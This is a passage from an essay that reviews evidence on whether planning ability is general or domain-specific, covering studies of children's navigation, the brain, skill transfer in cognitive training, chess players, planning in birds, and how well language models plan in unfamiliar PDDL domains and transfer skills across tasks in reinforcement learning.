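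Spelke replied with a 2006 study, done with Lee and Shusterman, in which disoriented four-year-olds in a round room used a distinctive container to find a toy hidden inside it, but not to work out which of two identical containers held the toy. Perhaps children use landmarks only as direct markers of a place, through a separate system, and the system that restores their sense of direction still uses only shape. If so, that second system is an encapsulated module, but it handles only a small part of finding a toy, and the child's search as a whole can still use both shape and landmarks.

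### Brain regions for hard problems and for language

Brain imaging can show whether different kinds of thinking use the same parts of the brain. The neuroscientist John Duncan coined the term "multiple-demand network" for regions in the frontal and parietal lobes that become more active when almost any task gets harder. In 2013, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher scanned people doing easier and harder versions of seven tasks, including arithmetic, remembering positions and ignoring misleading information. They analysed each person's brain separately, because averaging over many people can make neighbouring regions look like one. The same regions responded more to the harder versions across these tasks.

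Some of these regions sit right next to others that respond mainly to language. Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher found in 2011 that these language areas responded strongly when people read sentences but showed little or no response to arithmetic, memory tasks or music. Both kinds of region lie within Broca's area, which researchers long associated with speech. That may explain some of the evidence that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites against dedicated brain regions, such as the finding that Broca's area also helps people recognise and sequence actions. But the encyclopedia also cites evidence from elsewhere in the brain, including a region for faces that also responds to cars and birds.

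A brain scan can't prove that two tasks use the same neurons, because the smallest unit it measures contains hundreds of thousands of them, and each task could use different ones. Studies of brain damage can provide further evidence. In a 2018 study of 80 patients, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues found that damage to the multiple-demand network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, while damage to the language regions did not. In 2005, Varley and colleagues described three men who had lost most of their grammar but could still do arithmetic, including problems that depended on the order of the numbers.

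These findings are evidence against the idea that language joins the mind's modules together, since people with very little language can still do complex reasoning. They also suggest that solving new problems depends on something quite general, though not necessarily a general planner. The network might instead provide attention and short-term memory to many specialised planners. Its activity tends to fall as people practise a task, which fits the idea that people learn new domains with general mechanisms and then rely more on specialised skills.

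### How much of the mind is sealed off

The clearest evidence for encapsulation is that toddlers in small rooms don't use the blue wall to find their bearings, even though they can see it. Even this finding concerns only a basic part of navigation, and the effect weakens in larger rooms. The evidence from R.M. and the language regions shows that abilities can be separate, but that doesn't necessarily mean they are encapsulated.

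The evidence for integration is stronger for planning. People who solve the card problem draw on whatever they know about the situation, adults combine the shape and colour of a room, and one network contributes to many kinds of hard tasks. None of these experiments found separate planners for hunting and making alliances. They did find that a person can lack the knowledge or understanding to deal with one kind of situation, as R.M. did with cheats, while reasoning normally about others. Such a gap is enough to make someone's plans much better in some domains than in others.

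## Whether planning skill carries over in people and animals

R.M.'s brain injury left him good at spotting dangers but bad at spotting cheats. Practice might make a healthy person's planning just as uneven if what people learn in one field doesn't help them in others. Transfer is the effect of learning one task on performance at another, and psychologists have measured it for more than a century. If planning is a general skill, one might expect years of planning chess moves to make someone much better at planning a journey or a budget.

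### What practice does for other tasks

Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, call transfer near when two domains are closely related, as when studying algebra helps with geometry, and far when they have little to do with each other, as if studying algebra improved someone's Chinese. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed in 1901 that transfer depends on how many elements two tasks share, which would make near transfer common and far transfer rare. Yudkowsky could accept that theory, because he claims hard problems share much more than people realise.

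Most recent experiments concern cognitive training, in which people practise demanding tasks in the hope of becoming sharper in general. In a typical working-memory exercise, a trainee watches a series of letters and presses a key whenever one matches the letter two places earlier. Researchers then check whether the trainees improved more than a control group on other memory tasks (near transfer) and on tests of reasoning, speed or language (far transfer).

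*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined several meta-analyses, each averaging many experiments, with almost 22,000 participants in total. They covered working-memory training, video games, music lessons, chess lessons and games that involve physical exercise. The table gives the average benefits in standard deviations. A benefit of 0.12 would be a little under two points on an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points.

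| | All studies | Active control groups only, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Near transfer from working-memory training | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Far transfer from all the programmes | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The type of control group matters because people who know they are in training expect to improve and may try harder in the final tests. A passive control group does nothing special, so it has no such expectation. An active control group works on another engaging and demanding task, which makes the comparison fairer.

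The correction for publication bias is needed because the experiments were small. A typical one had about 20 people per group, enough to reliably detect only a very large benefit. Detecting a benefit of 0.30 would take about 175 people per group. Small studies that find a significant benefit usually overestimate its size, and journals are more likely to publish them than studies that find no benefit.

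With both adjustments, far transfer disappeared for every kind of training. Gobet and Sala list ten combinations of programme and age group, such as chess for children and video games for older adults, and the corrected averages all lie between −0.03 and 0.02. Near transfer shrank but remained. Sala and Gobet found in *Working memory training in typically developing children* that near transfer was larger when the test more closely resembled the training, as Thorndike and Woodworth would have predicted.

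Some researchers dispute these conclusions. *Near and far transfer: Is music special?* objects to how Sala and Gobet separated near transfer from far, and its reanalysis of their data on music lessons finds a significant benefit. Of the 16 meta-analyses reviewed in *Training Willpower*, ten found near transfer and four found far transfer. Even near transfer is uncertain in some groups. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* pooled six trials with 376 older adults and found an average effect of 0.14, with a margin of error that includes zero.

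The evidence most relevant to planning is also the thinnest. Chess lessons probably involve more looking ahead than the other programmes, but only three of the chess samples had an active control group. We can be fairly confident that a course of memory exercises doesn't improve people's general reasoning, but much less confident that years of practice at planning in one field wouldn't improve planning in another.

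### A common factor that practice may not change

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman reported this for school subjects in 1904, and psychologists have found it in nearly every large set of tests since. A single statistical factor, usually called general intelligence, typically accounts for around 40% of the differences between people's scores. This correlation may seem odd, since training one ability does not improve the others.

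Similarly, long legs help in both sprinting and the high jump, so people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. But practising the high jump does little for sprinting, because it improves jumping technique rather than leg length.

Suppose a person's score in each field is *a* + *b*, where *a* is the same in every field and *b* is specific to one. If *a* accounts for 40% of the variation between people and the different *b*s are unrelated, scores in any two fields will correlate at 0.4. Practising chess raises only the *b* for chess, so the person's scores in other fields don't change. Sala and colleagues give a similar explanation for people who excel in several fields. Such people, they argue, learn faster and process information better than most, so they don't need to carry skill from one field to the next.

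Some common factors improve with practice. Running strengthens the heart and lungs, which also helps with cycling. Schooling may do something similar for mental abilities. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found in 2018 that an extra year of education raises IQ scores by roughly one to five points. A year of school is far longer and more varied than a course of memory exercises, and the case for shared planners also depends on varied training. But school might raise scores by improving many specific skills rather than the common factor.

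The common factor may not be a single mechanism in the mind, either. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests would correlate if each drew on a different selection from a large stock of small abilities, even if no ability contributed to every test. Two tests that each depend equally on ten such abilities, five of them shared, will correlate at 0.5. We would therefore expect the same correlations whether people had one all-purpose planner or many small skills that different problems require in different combinations.

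### How well tests of planning agree

The best-known test of planning is the Tower of London, which the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice introduced in 1982 to study patients with damage to the frontal lobes. It has three balls of different colours and three pegs, one that can hold three balls, one that can hold two and one that can hold only one. The player has to turn one arrangement into another by moving one ball at a time, and can't move a ball that has another on top of it.

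Suppose the tall peg holds a black ball with a white one on top, and a grey ball sits on the middle peg. The goal is to swap the black and white balls. The player moves the white ball to the short peg, the black ball onto the grey one, the white ball back to the tall peg, and the black ball on top of it. Both balls have to leave the tall peg even though both end up there, so a player who only makes moves that look like progress will get stuck. The puzzle has just 36 possible arrangements, but it is hard for people because they are supposed to work out the whole sequence in their heads before they start.

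In *Rethinking planning metrics*, Cunningham, Bavelier and Green (2025) found negligible correlations between people's scores on three planning tests, and the correlations changed from one sample of participants to the next. The tests were the Tower of London; the Zoo Map test, in which people plan a route through a zoo while following a set of rules; and the Traveling Salesperson Problems, in which they draw the shortest path through a set of points. If planning were one skill, people who did well on one of these tests would tend to do well on the others.

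In *Evaluating planning through play* (2025), the same researchers then had 67 students play four short computer games that require thinking several steps ahead, and a fifth that mainly requires speed. Scores on the four planning games correlated with each other at between 0.15 and 0.42, higher than the correlations among the standard tests. But the two games with the highest correlation also correlated with the speed game, so quick reactions may explain much of their relationship. Two others, Factory Balls and Grabbot, correlated at 0.31 and had no such link to the speed game. Even so, differences in scores on one account for only about a tenth of the differences on the other. Most correlations between the games and the standard planning tests were below 0.17, the level under which the researchers inferred no relationship.

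These results count against a single planning skill, but less than they appear to, because unreliable tests make correlations look smaller than they are. If half of the variation in each test's scores is luck, two tests of abilities that correlate at 0.5 will show a correlation of only 0.25. The participants were students at one university, who probably differ less in ability than the general population, which also lowers the correlations.

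A larger study found evidence to the contrary. Lin and Ma (2024), in *The Cognitive Components of Complex Planning*, gave 476 people nine tasks online, including a two-player game called Four-in-a-Row, two simpler planning tasks, and tests of reasoning and memory. They found moderate correlations among most of the measures. People therefore probably use some of the same abilities to plan in several of these tasks, though those abilities may be general reasoning or memory rather than anything specific to planning.

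### Chess players and the Tower of London

Chess players are a natural group to test because they have often spent thousands of hours planning moves ahead. Unterrainer and colleagues gave the Tower of London, a planning puzzle, to 25 chess players and 25 people who didn't play (*Planning abilities and chess*, 2006). The chess players solved more problems, and their advantage was largest on the difficult ones. The two groups did equally well on tests of fluid intelligence and working memory, so the chess players' advantage wasn't simply due to greater general ability.

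However, the chess players also took longer, especially on problems they went on to get wrong. They might just have been more willing to keep thinking, with no special skill at planning. In 2011, Unterrainer and colleagues tested this by limiting how long people could plan. The chess players' advantage fell from 0.72 standard deviations in the earlier study to 0.25, too small to distinguish from chance.

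The later result weakens the case for transfer without refuting it, because its margin of error (−0.34 to 0.84) includes the 2006 figure. Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić (2025), in *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, also point out that looking ahead takes time in both chess and the puzzle, so a time limit may prevent skilled planners from using their skill. If chess had taught players to think longer before acting, that habit would itself be useful in many fields.

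Campitelli and colleagues tested much stronger players than either earlier study had. Their 25 Argentine players, seven of them grandmasters, solved 97.6% of the Tower of London problems, compared with 72.0% for a group of psychology students. The difference, 1.23 standard deviations, is one of the largest found between chess players and other people on a general mental test. But the test had only five problems, and the researchers didn't record how long people took or measure their intelligence.

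None of the three studies can show that chess caused the difference, because people who plan well may be more likely to take up chess and stay with it. An experiment would have to randomly assign people to learn chess and wait years for some to become experts. Some evidence goes against the idea that better planners make better chess players, at least among beginners. PsyPost's *pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* describes a study in which novices' memory for real chess positions predicted their ratings, while their scores on planning measures such as the Tower of Hanoi did not.

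Chess skill may carry over so little because it relies on patterns specific to chess. According to a long-standing theory that Campitelli and colleagues describe, experts memorise many typical arrangements of pieces, each linked to typical moves. When they look ahead, they imagine a move, recognise a pattern in the resulting position, and use it to find the next move to consider. Their search therefore depends on chess patterns at every step, like a planner that cannot be separated from its domain. A top grandmaster who plays half a dozen other grandmasters at once has little time to look ahead, but is only slightly weaker than in a normal tournament. Looking ahead still matters, since differences in skill predict results less well when games are very fast.

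### Jays that save food for breakfast

Studying animals could show whether good planning can exist in only one domain, since natural selection may have produced an animal that plans well for only one purpose. The best-known candidate is the western scrub-jay, a North American bird that hides food and comes back for it.

In 2007, Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues kept jays in a cage with a room at each end. Each jay spent three mornings in a room where it always got breakfast and three in a room where it never did. In the evenings the birds ate powdered pine nuts, which they couldn't hide. Then, one evening, the researchers unexpectedly gave them whole pine nuts, which they could hide in either room. The jays hid about three times as many in the room without breakfast as in the other. In a second experiment, the jays always got peanuts for breakfast in one room and dog food in the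 other. When given both foods in the evening, they tended to hide each food in the room that lacked it.

The jays had never had a chance to hide food in these rooms, so they couldn't have learned from experience that doing so helped. That rules out the simplest kind of habit, but it doesn't prove that the birds imagined the next morning. They might have an instinct to hide food in places where they have gone without it, which would produce the same behaviour without prediction, and so without planning.

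In 2021, Piero Amodio and colleagues designed an experiment in which planning and this rule would lead to different patterns of hiding. They tested Eurasian jays, a related species, and found neither pattern. The birds spread their food evenly, which makes the earlier results harder to interpret.

Even if the scrub-jays did foresee a hungry morning, their planning could still be confined to food. The psychologist David Premack argued in 2007 that animals' abilities are mostly adaptations to a single goal, whereas people can use theirs for many. If he is right, the jays would be narrow planners, though their planning involves little more than choosing where to put a nut.

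### Ravens with tools and tokens

Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath tried to avoid this problem by giving ravens tasks they don't face in the wild. In their 2017 study, five ravens learned to open a box of food by dropping a stone tool into it, and to swap a token with a person for food. The researchers later took the box away, offered the birds a tray holding the tool among useless objects, and brought the box back 15 minutes later. In both the tool and token tests, the ravens picked the right object about four times in five, and they did at least as well when they had to wait 17 hours. They also usually chose the tool over a small treat they could eat at once.

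Wild ravens neither use tools like this nor barter, so an instinct for either activity can't explain the results. But the birds had learned to associate the tool with food, and Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf objected that this could be enough to explain them. If a tool has led to good food many times, a raven may come to value it for its own sake and prefer it to objects that have never led to anything, or even to a small treat. When the box reappears, the sight of it sets off the practised action of dropping the tool in. The bird never has to predict that the box will return. Johan Lind showed in 2018 that a computer model that learns only by association and cannot look ahead could reproduce much of what the ravens did.

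In a better test, past rewards don't indicate which tool to choose. In 2020, Markus Boeckle and colleagues taught New Caledonian crows to use different tools on different devices. A crow saw one device with food in it, chose among several objects five minutes later, and got access to the device ten minutes after that. More than one of the tools had earned food before, so the crow had to choose based on which device it had seen, and the crows chose correctly. Association could still explain this result, because seeing a device might make the matching tool more attractive for a while, but the explanation has to be more elaborate than it was for the ravens.

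The crows faced a harder choice than the ravens, but New Caledonian crows make and use tools in the wild, so an evolved specialisation for tools could have helped them. The ravens' task was unfamiliar, but habit could explain their choice. To show flexible planning convincingly, an animal would have to choose correctly on the first attempt, in a task unlike anything its species does, when all the options had been rewarded equally often before. To show that its planning was also general, it would have to succeed in several tasks with little in common. The ravens' success with both tools and tokens goes a small way towards showing this.

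### What people can do before training begins

Adults can already plan in many domains before they join a training study, so the finding that practice at one task does little for others doesn't establish that human planning is modular. Someone who starts chess at 30 has been planning meals, journeys and arguments for decades, and chess lessons may add knowledge of chess without changing their general planning ability.

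The earlier toy calculation, in which a shared planner took 100 units of training to build and each new domain took another 20, gives the same result. An adult who already has the shared planner needs 20 units to learn chess and later 20 to learn logistics, and would need the same 20 for logistics without having learned chess. Learning chess doesn't help with logistics, even though both depend on the same planner. Separate planners for chess and logistics would also produce no transfer, so we can't tell from a lack of transfer which kind of mind people have.

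The speed at which people become competent in an unfamiliar domain is more informative. A new dispatcher can put together a sensible delivery schedule within days, and hardly anyone learns to plan from nothing that quickly. The dispatcher must be reusing existing abilities, whether one general planner or many smaller skills.

A neural network starts training with no abilities, so training has to build any planning ability it ends up with. In people, evolution and childhood build that ability, and no experiment on adults repeats the process. Cognitive training is more like fine-tuning a language model, because pretraining has already given the model some ability to plan in many domains. If fine-tuning the model to plan deliveries didn't improve its planning in other domains, its planning could still be general. We would have to test it in those domains to find out how well it plans there.

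## Whether language models plan well in domains they were not trained on

The most direct way to test how well a model's planning generalizes is to give it problems from a domain it has never practised. Recent tests of this kind have produced results that seem to conflict. In one study, a small model trained on ten domains failed every problem in two new ones. In another, the best commercial models solved about as many problems as specialised planning software, and the strongest did nearly as well after the researchers replaced every name with a random string.

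### A small model trained on ten domains

In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained it on 40,000 PDDL problems, 4,000 from each of ten domains, including Blocksworld, ferries, lifts and parking. Each problem came with a valid plan from a conventional planner. The model then wrote plans for new problems, and VAL, a standard plan validator, checked every step.

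On 1,000 new problems from the same ten domains, 82.9% of the model's plans were valid. It solved every test problem in two domains but only 16% in one about satellites. On 500 problems from two domains it hadn't trained on, Rover and Briefcase, it produced no valid plans.

In the new domains, the model wrote its plans in the correct format, gave each action the right kinds of object and seldom broke the rules. But the plans looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model could apparently work out from the domain file which actions were possible, but not which ones to choose. Its ability to search did not carry over, and search is the part that different domains would share if planning had a common core.

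Belcamino and colleagues tested how much the model depended on familiar words by training another version on problems in which arbitrary codes replaced the names of all actions, objects and relations. The codes changed from one problem to the next, in both training and testing. The share of valid plans across the ten domains fell to 71.4%, but the effect varied by domain. The share fell from 98% to zero in the Maintenance domain and rose from 90% to 100% in Blocksworld.

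A further version kept the original names but wrote the same plans more compactly, without timestamps and brackets. The overall score fell to 72.2%, and the Blocksworld score fell from 90% to 4%. A system that worked only from the structure of a problem would have done equally well in either format. But both changes also alter how the model splits text into pieces, so the drops don't show exactly how much of the structure it understood.

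Fine-tuning on finished plans rewards a model for reproducing one particular plan even when others would work, which may encourage it to memorise. The researchers therefore tried reinforcement learning as well. They used VAL to check each plan and gave the model a full point for a valid plan, a tenth of a point for a legal plan that missed the goal, and a small penalty for an impossible action. This raised a partly trained model's success rate from 51.9% to 78.1% in the ten familiar domains, but the model still solved no problems in the other two.

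In the earlier toy calculation, which used invented numbers, a shared planner needed fewer resources than separate ones once there were three domains. For this model, even ten domains were not enough for planning skill to transfer. Belcamino and colleagues suggest that transfer might start only with many more domains or a larger model. They regard their result as strong evidence about their own set-up, but not as conclusive about fine-tuning in general.

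### Frontier models on problems with meaningless names

Corrêa and colleagues tested much larger models on 360 problems, 45 from each of eight domains. They generated new problems, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. Some problems were very large, with up to 477 blocks to stack and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but could not run any software. The conventional planners had half an hour for each problem.

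The table gives the number of problems solved, first with the original names and then with random strings in place of every name.

| | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than Scorpion Maidu, a planner that won a track of the 2023 planning competition. But it used far more computing power than conventional planners, which run on a single processor core and can solve some of these problems in seconds.

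The stronger models also depended less on names. When random strings replaced the names, the number of problems solved fell by 41% for DeepSeek-R1, 26% for GPT-5 and under 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini wrote much more reasoning on the renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Other models still rely heavily on names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the relations in Blocksworld problems, such as the one that records whether a block is clear. The solutions stayed the same, but a language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40% with complete renaming. The model attempted a plan every time, but more of its plans contained malformed or impossible actions as the renaming increased.

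These results do not prove that Gemini can plan in domains it was not trained on. Corrêa and colleagues tested it on new problems from eight existing domains that were already described online. A model might recognise a domain despite the random names and recall what people have written about it. The researchers checked for this in Gemini's written reasoning and found that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone. In Sokoban, for example, the player pushes boxes around a grid, and a model can recognise that arrangement whatever the boxes are called.

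But Gemini never identified the other four domains: Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner. If its success depended on recognising the domain, it should have solved far fewer problems in these four once the names were changed. It failed on only 7 of the 141 problems it had solved there with the original names, compared with a net loss of 7 out of 104 in the four domains it recognised. Recognising a domain therefore seems to have helped little, although a model might draw on a familiar pattern without mentioning it in its reasoning.

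Gemini's scores also varied by domain. It beat every conventional planner in Spanner and Childsnack, where plans repeat the same few actions, and in Blocksworld, where it often used the recipe of putting every block on the table first. It did worse in Rovers, where it solved 16 problems and the best planner solved 34, and in Sokoban, where it solved 15 and the best planner solved 22. In Sokoban, one wrong push can leave a box stuck for good, so a player has to look ahead. Gemini may therefore be better at finding recipes than at searching. Still, it solved 44 of the 45 renamed Spanner problems, apparently by working out a recipe from the rules alone without recognising the domain, and that ability is useful in many domains.

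### Domains that nobody had published

Researchers can avoid testing models on familiar domains by writing new ones. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) introduces two, one about assigning internet traffic to servers and another about moving patients between hospital beds. It tests models on these and three classic domains, describing each problem in ordinary English and checking the plans against a hidden PDDL version.

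The new domains were not systematically harder for the models than the classic ones. This is evidence against the idea that language models can plan only in domains that are well covered in their training data. But the shortest solutions in the new domains took between 2 and 11 actions, while those in the classic delivery domain took up to 63, so the new problems may have been easier in other ways. That could have hidden a penalty for unfamiliarity. The researchers warn, though, that length is a poor guide to difficulty, because a long plan may only repeat a simple pattern.

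The study appeared in October 2026, but its four models date from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers chose models without special training in long reasoning because they wanted to test ways of prompting such models. The best result came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which solved 23 of the 40 solvable problems when it answered directly and 31 when prompted to think step by step first.

The models had two weaknesses in both old and new domains. When they had to act one step at a time instead of writing out a plan in advance, the best model solved only 16 of the 40 problems. The models could look up the current state at any time, but did so before only 7% of their actions. They also rarely noticed when a problem had no solution, doing so in 32 of 360 attempts, and nearly always tried to solve it anyway. A conventional planner can prove that a small problem has no solution by searching every reachable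 state.

### What could explain the difference

Gemini planned well in unfamiliar domains, while Belcamino and colleagues' model failed completely outside the ten domains it was trained on. The most obvious difference between them is size. Google does not publish the size of Gemini, but DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, almost 400 times as many as Belcamino and colleagues' model. A small model may be able to learn a separate method for each of ten domains but not a good general method.

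Breadth of training is another possible explanation. Frontier models have been trained on a huge variety of tasks, and the case for a shared planner depends on variety. The small model had also learned from broad text before it was fine-tuned on ten domains, but it probably had little general planning ability for the fine-tuning to destroy. Belcamino and colleagues considered applying reinforcement learning directly to the original model and found that it hardly ever earned a reward.

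The models also differed in how much they could reason before answering. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word, so it has to do any long search in writing. Gemini could write out tens of thousands of tokens of attempts and abandon the bad ones before writing its plan. The small model learned to write the plan straight away, so it had to commit to a first action before exploring any alternatives, and it couldn't take an action back. Training a model this way mostly rewards guessing the next action from familiar patterns, which is of little use in a new domain. The plans that wandered without breaking the rules fit this explanation well.

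OpenAI's models also suggest that reasoning matters. GPT-4.1 was a large model with very broad training, but it wasn't built to reason at length, and it solved very few of the problems. GPT-5 was built to reason at length, and it solved more than half of the problems with the original names. Size and broad training were therefore not enough, though a model may well need both before long reasoning helps. It would help to know whether the small model would still fail in new domains if it had learned to reason at length about the original ten.

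### Training on one subject and testing on others

Comparisons between finished models leave many differences uncontrolled. A cleaner method is to train separate copies of one model on different subjects and give all the copies the same tests. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, did this with Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. They used reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from each of four subjects. In the logic problems, the solver had to work out who was a knight, who always tells the truth, and who was a knave, who always lies. The puzzles came in 36 types.

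Each row of the table shows how many percentage points a copy gained on the four tests.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The model's mathematics score rose whichever subject it trained on. Training on riddles about liars raised it almost as much as training on mathematics did. But training on mathematics raised the logic score only from 21% to 30%, while training on logic raised it to 98%. The puzzle score improved even less from training on the other subjects.

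The gains from reinforcement learning transfer mostly to mathematics and, to a lesser extent, to science. If the training strengthened a single core of planning that all four subjects use, training on any one subject should improve the others. The results for logic are particularly hard to reconcile with a common core. Knights-and-knaves problems state all their rules and require almost no background knowledge, so a better general method should have been enough to raise the score.

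The order of training also mattered. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and then science, it scored 83% in mathematics and 41% in science. With the order reversed, it scored 78% and 25%. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored 95% in logic, compared with 88% for one trained on logic alone in the same series of tests. This somewhat supports the idea that training on several domains at once helps models apply what they learn in one to another, although the mathematics score was slightly lower than after training on mathematics alone.

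*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance with a 3-billion-parameter model and a different set of tasks. Training on algorithmic tasks, which involve following and devising procedures, raised the model's score in algebra from 24% to 53% and in geometry from 1% to 23%. Training on games raised the algebra score by 22 points. But no training helped much with games, the category with the tasks most like planning. Training on algebra raised the games score by less than a point, and training on logic lowered it by about the same amount. Even a model trained on other games solved only 3% of problems in a new one, so the games may have been too hard for a model of that size.

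### Agents that practise in one environment

Those experiments mostly used questions with a single answer. Tasks for agents test planning more directly, because an agent takes actions and sees their results over many steps. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used four simulated environments in which an agent reads a description of its situation and replies with an action. The agent looks for a product that fits a customer's request in WebShop, does household chores in ALFWorld, carries out laboratory experiments in SciWorld, and pushes a box to a target in Sokoban.

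A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B could hardly do anything in the laboratory, so the researchers first gave it some experience of three of the environments. They then applied reinforcement learning in one environment at a time and tested the result in the other three. Performance fell in all twelve comparisons. Training on Sokoban, for instance, raised success at Sokoban from 14% to 50%, but lowered it from 22% to 20% at household chores, from 38% to 34% at shopping and from 18% to 13% in the laboratory.

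The losses were smallest after practice in the laboratory and at Sokoban, which both require long plans and give the agent a lot of information. Similarity between tasks mattered less than expected. Household chores resemble laboratory work in that both involve finding, moving and using objects, but agents that had practised chores did worse in the laboratory than agents that had practised Sokoban (10% against 13%). Practising hard planning may therefore preserve some general ability that easier practice reduces.

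With only four environments, that pattern could be a coincidence. Liu and colleagues tested the part of their explanation about information by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent read. Agents that practised with these distractions usually kept more of their ability in other environments, which supports that part. The researchers found no way to make an environment's planning harder without changing the task, so the evidence for the part about planning is still only a correlation.

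Some agents were trained without written reasoning. One that practised Sokoban this way improved its success rate at the game by 61 points, compared with 36 for the agent that reasoned, but it managed only 9% of household chores, compared with 20%. It had become better at Sokoban and worse at everything else, as one would expect if it had learned a method specific to that game. Most of the other comparisons also favoured written reasoning, though one agent that had practised shopping did better in other domains without it.

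Skill does seem to carry over between planning tasks that are very close. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, trained models to plan trips by looking up flights, hotels and restaurants and fitting them to a traveller's budget and wishes. A 32-billion-parameter model went from meeting all the requirements in 0.6% of cases to 57%, after practising on only 180 requests. The researchers then tried it on three other kinds of planning problem:

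- Its score on a different test of trip planning rose from 11.3% to 19.5%.
- Its score at arranging meetings rose from 77.0% to 80.2%.
- Its score at scheduling calendars rose from 32.2% to 34.4%.

These gains are small compared with the improvement on the trained task, and they resemble the pattern of near transfer in people. A smaller model improved slightly on all three tests at first, but after longer training it scored lower on the trip and calendar tests than it had originally.

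### From puzzles to olympiad problems

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) examined a model's reasoning to find what it had carried from one subject to another, since a table of gains doesn't show this. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that already knew some mathematics and trained it further on four kinds of grid puzzle, with no mathematics. The model could hardly solve any puzzles at first, so they trained it to imitate correct solutions by a stronger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek before using reinforcement learning on the puzzles.

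The researchers tested the model on 100 very hard olympiad problems and gave it 32 attempts at each. It originally solved 16% of them at least once. This rose to 23% after imitation and to 36% after the most successful form of reinforcement learning. The chance of solving a problem on a single attempt rose only from 1.5% to 3.2%. The model was still very unreliable, but it could now occasionally reach solutions it had almost never reached before.

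To find out why, Maniparambil and colleagues sorted the model's reasoning into moves such as calculating, checking, proposing a hypothesis and backtracking. Before the puzzle training, an average attempt at an olympiad problem contained about three moves and almost never proposed a hypothesis or backtracked from one. After imitation, it contained about twenty moves, including four checks and two hypotheses. The model had learned these habits on grid puzzles involving bridges and ghosts, and it used them on mathematics without being prompted to.

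Ordinary reinforcement learning then produced longer chains of calculating and checking, but the model proposed 70% fewer hypotheses and backtracked 80% less. It had become good enough at the puzzles that its first approach usually worked, which is less often the case on Olympiad problems. When the researchers added a bonus for correct solutions that took an unusual route, the model regained some of its hypothesizing and backtracking, and the share of problems it solved rose from 29% to 36%.

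This supports Yudkowsky's first premise better than a rise in scores alone would. He claims that hard problems in different fields require the same operations, and here a model learned several such operations in one field and applied them in another. But the stronger model it imitated had probably developed its own habits partly by practising mathematics. On an easier mathematics competition, imitation raised the single-attempt success rate from 9% to 27%, and reinforcement learning added only two or three percentage points. Much of the apparent transfer from puzzles may therefore have been mathematical reasoning that the model copied from the stronger one.

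### What pretraining had already taught

A simpler explanation for why mathematics scores improve after almost any training is that the models had read a great deal of mathematics in pretraining and could already do more of it than they showed. Reinforcement learning on any subject may just get them to use what they know, for instance by working through a problem before answering. If so, training on riddles about liars can raise a model's mathematics score without teaching it any mathematics.

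Yang and colleagues favour this explanation. They suggest that their model had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, less science, and few problems like those in the logic and puzzle tests. That would explain the uneven results in the table, but this is a guess, because they did not measure how much of each subject the pretraining text contained.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained the same Qwen model on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, using a separate model to score its replies for quality without seeing a correct answer. The share of problems it solved on a standard mathematics test rose from 71.6% to 79.2%. Training on 5,000 mathematics problems, with a program to check the answers, raised it to 79.8%. Programming scores also rose by almost the same amount with either kind of training, from about 59% to more than 82%.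 The model is unlikely to have learned new mathematics from chat requests, so it must already have had most of the knowledge. Yin and colleagues point out that the scoring model may have helped by favouring sound reasoning.

The two studies also report very different starting scores for the same untrained model on the same 500 mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues' table starts from scores of about 40%, and none of their trained copies got above 67%, while Yin and colleagues measured 71.6% before any training. The way researchers prompt a model and read its answers can evidently affect its score more than training on another subject does. In Yang and colleagues' science test, which offers four choices per question, guessing should produce about 25%, but the untrained model scored around 10%. It must often have failed to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics or logic it still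 scored below 25%, so those gains are weak evidence that it understood science better.

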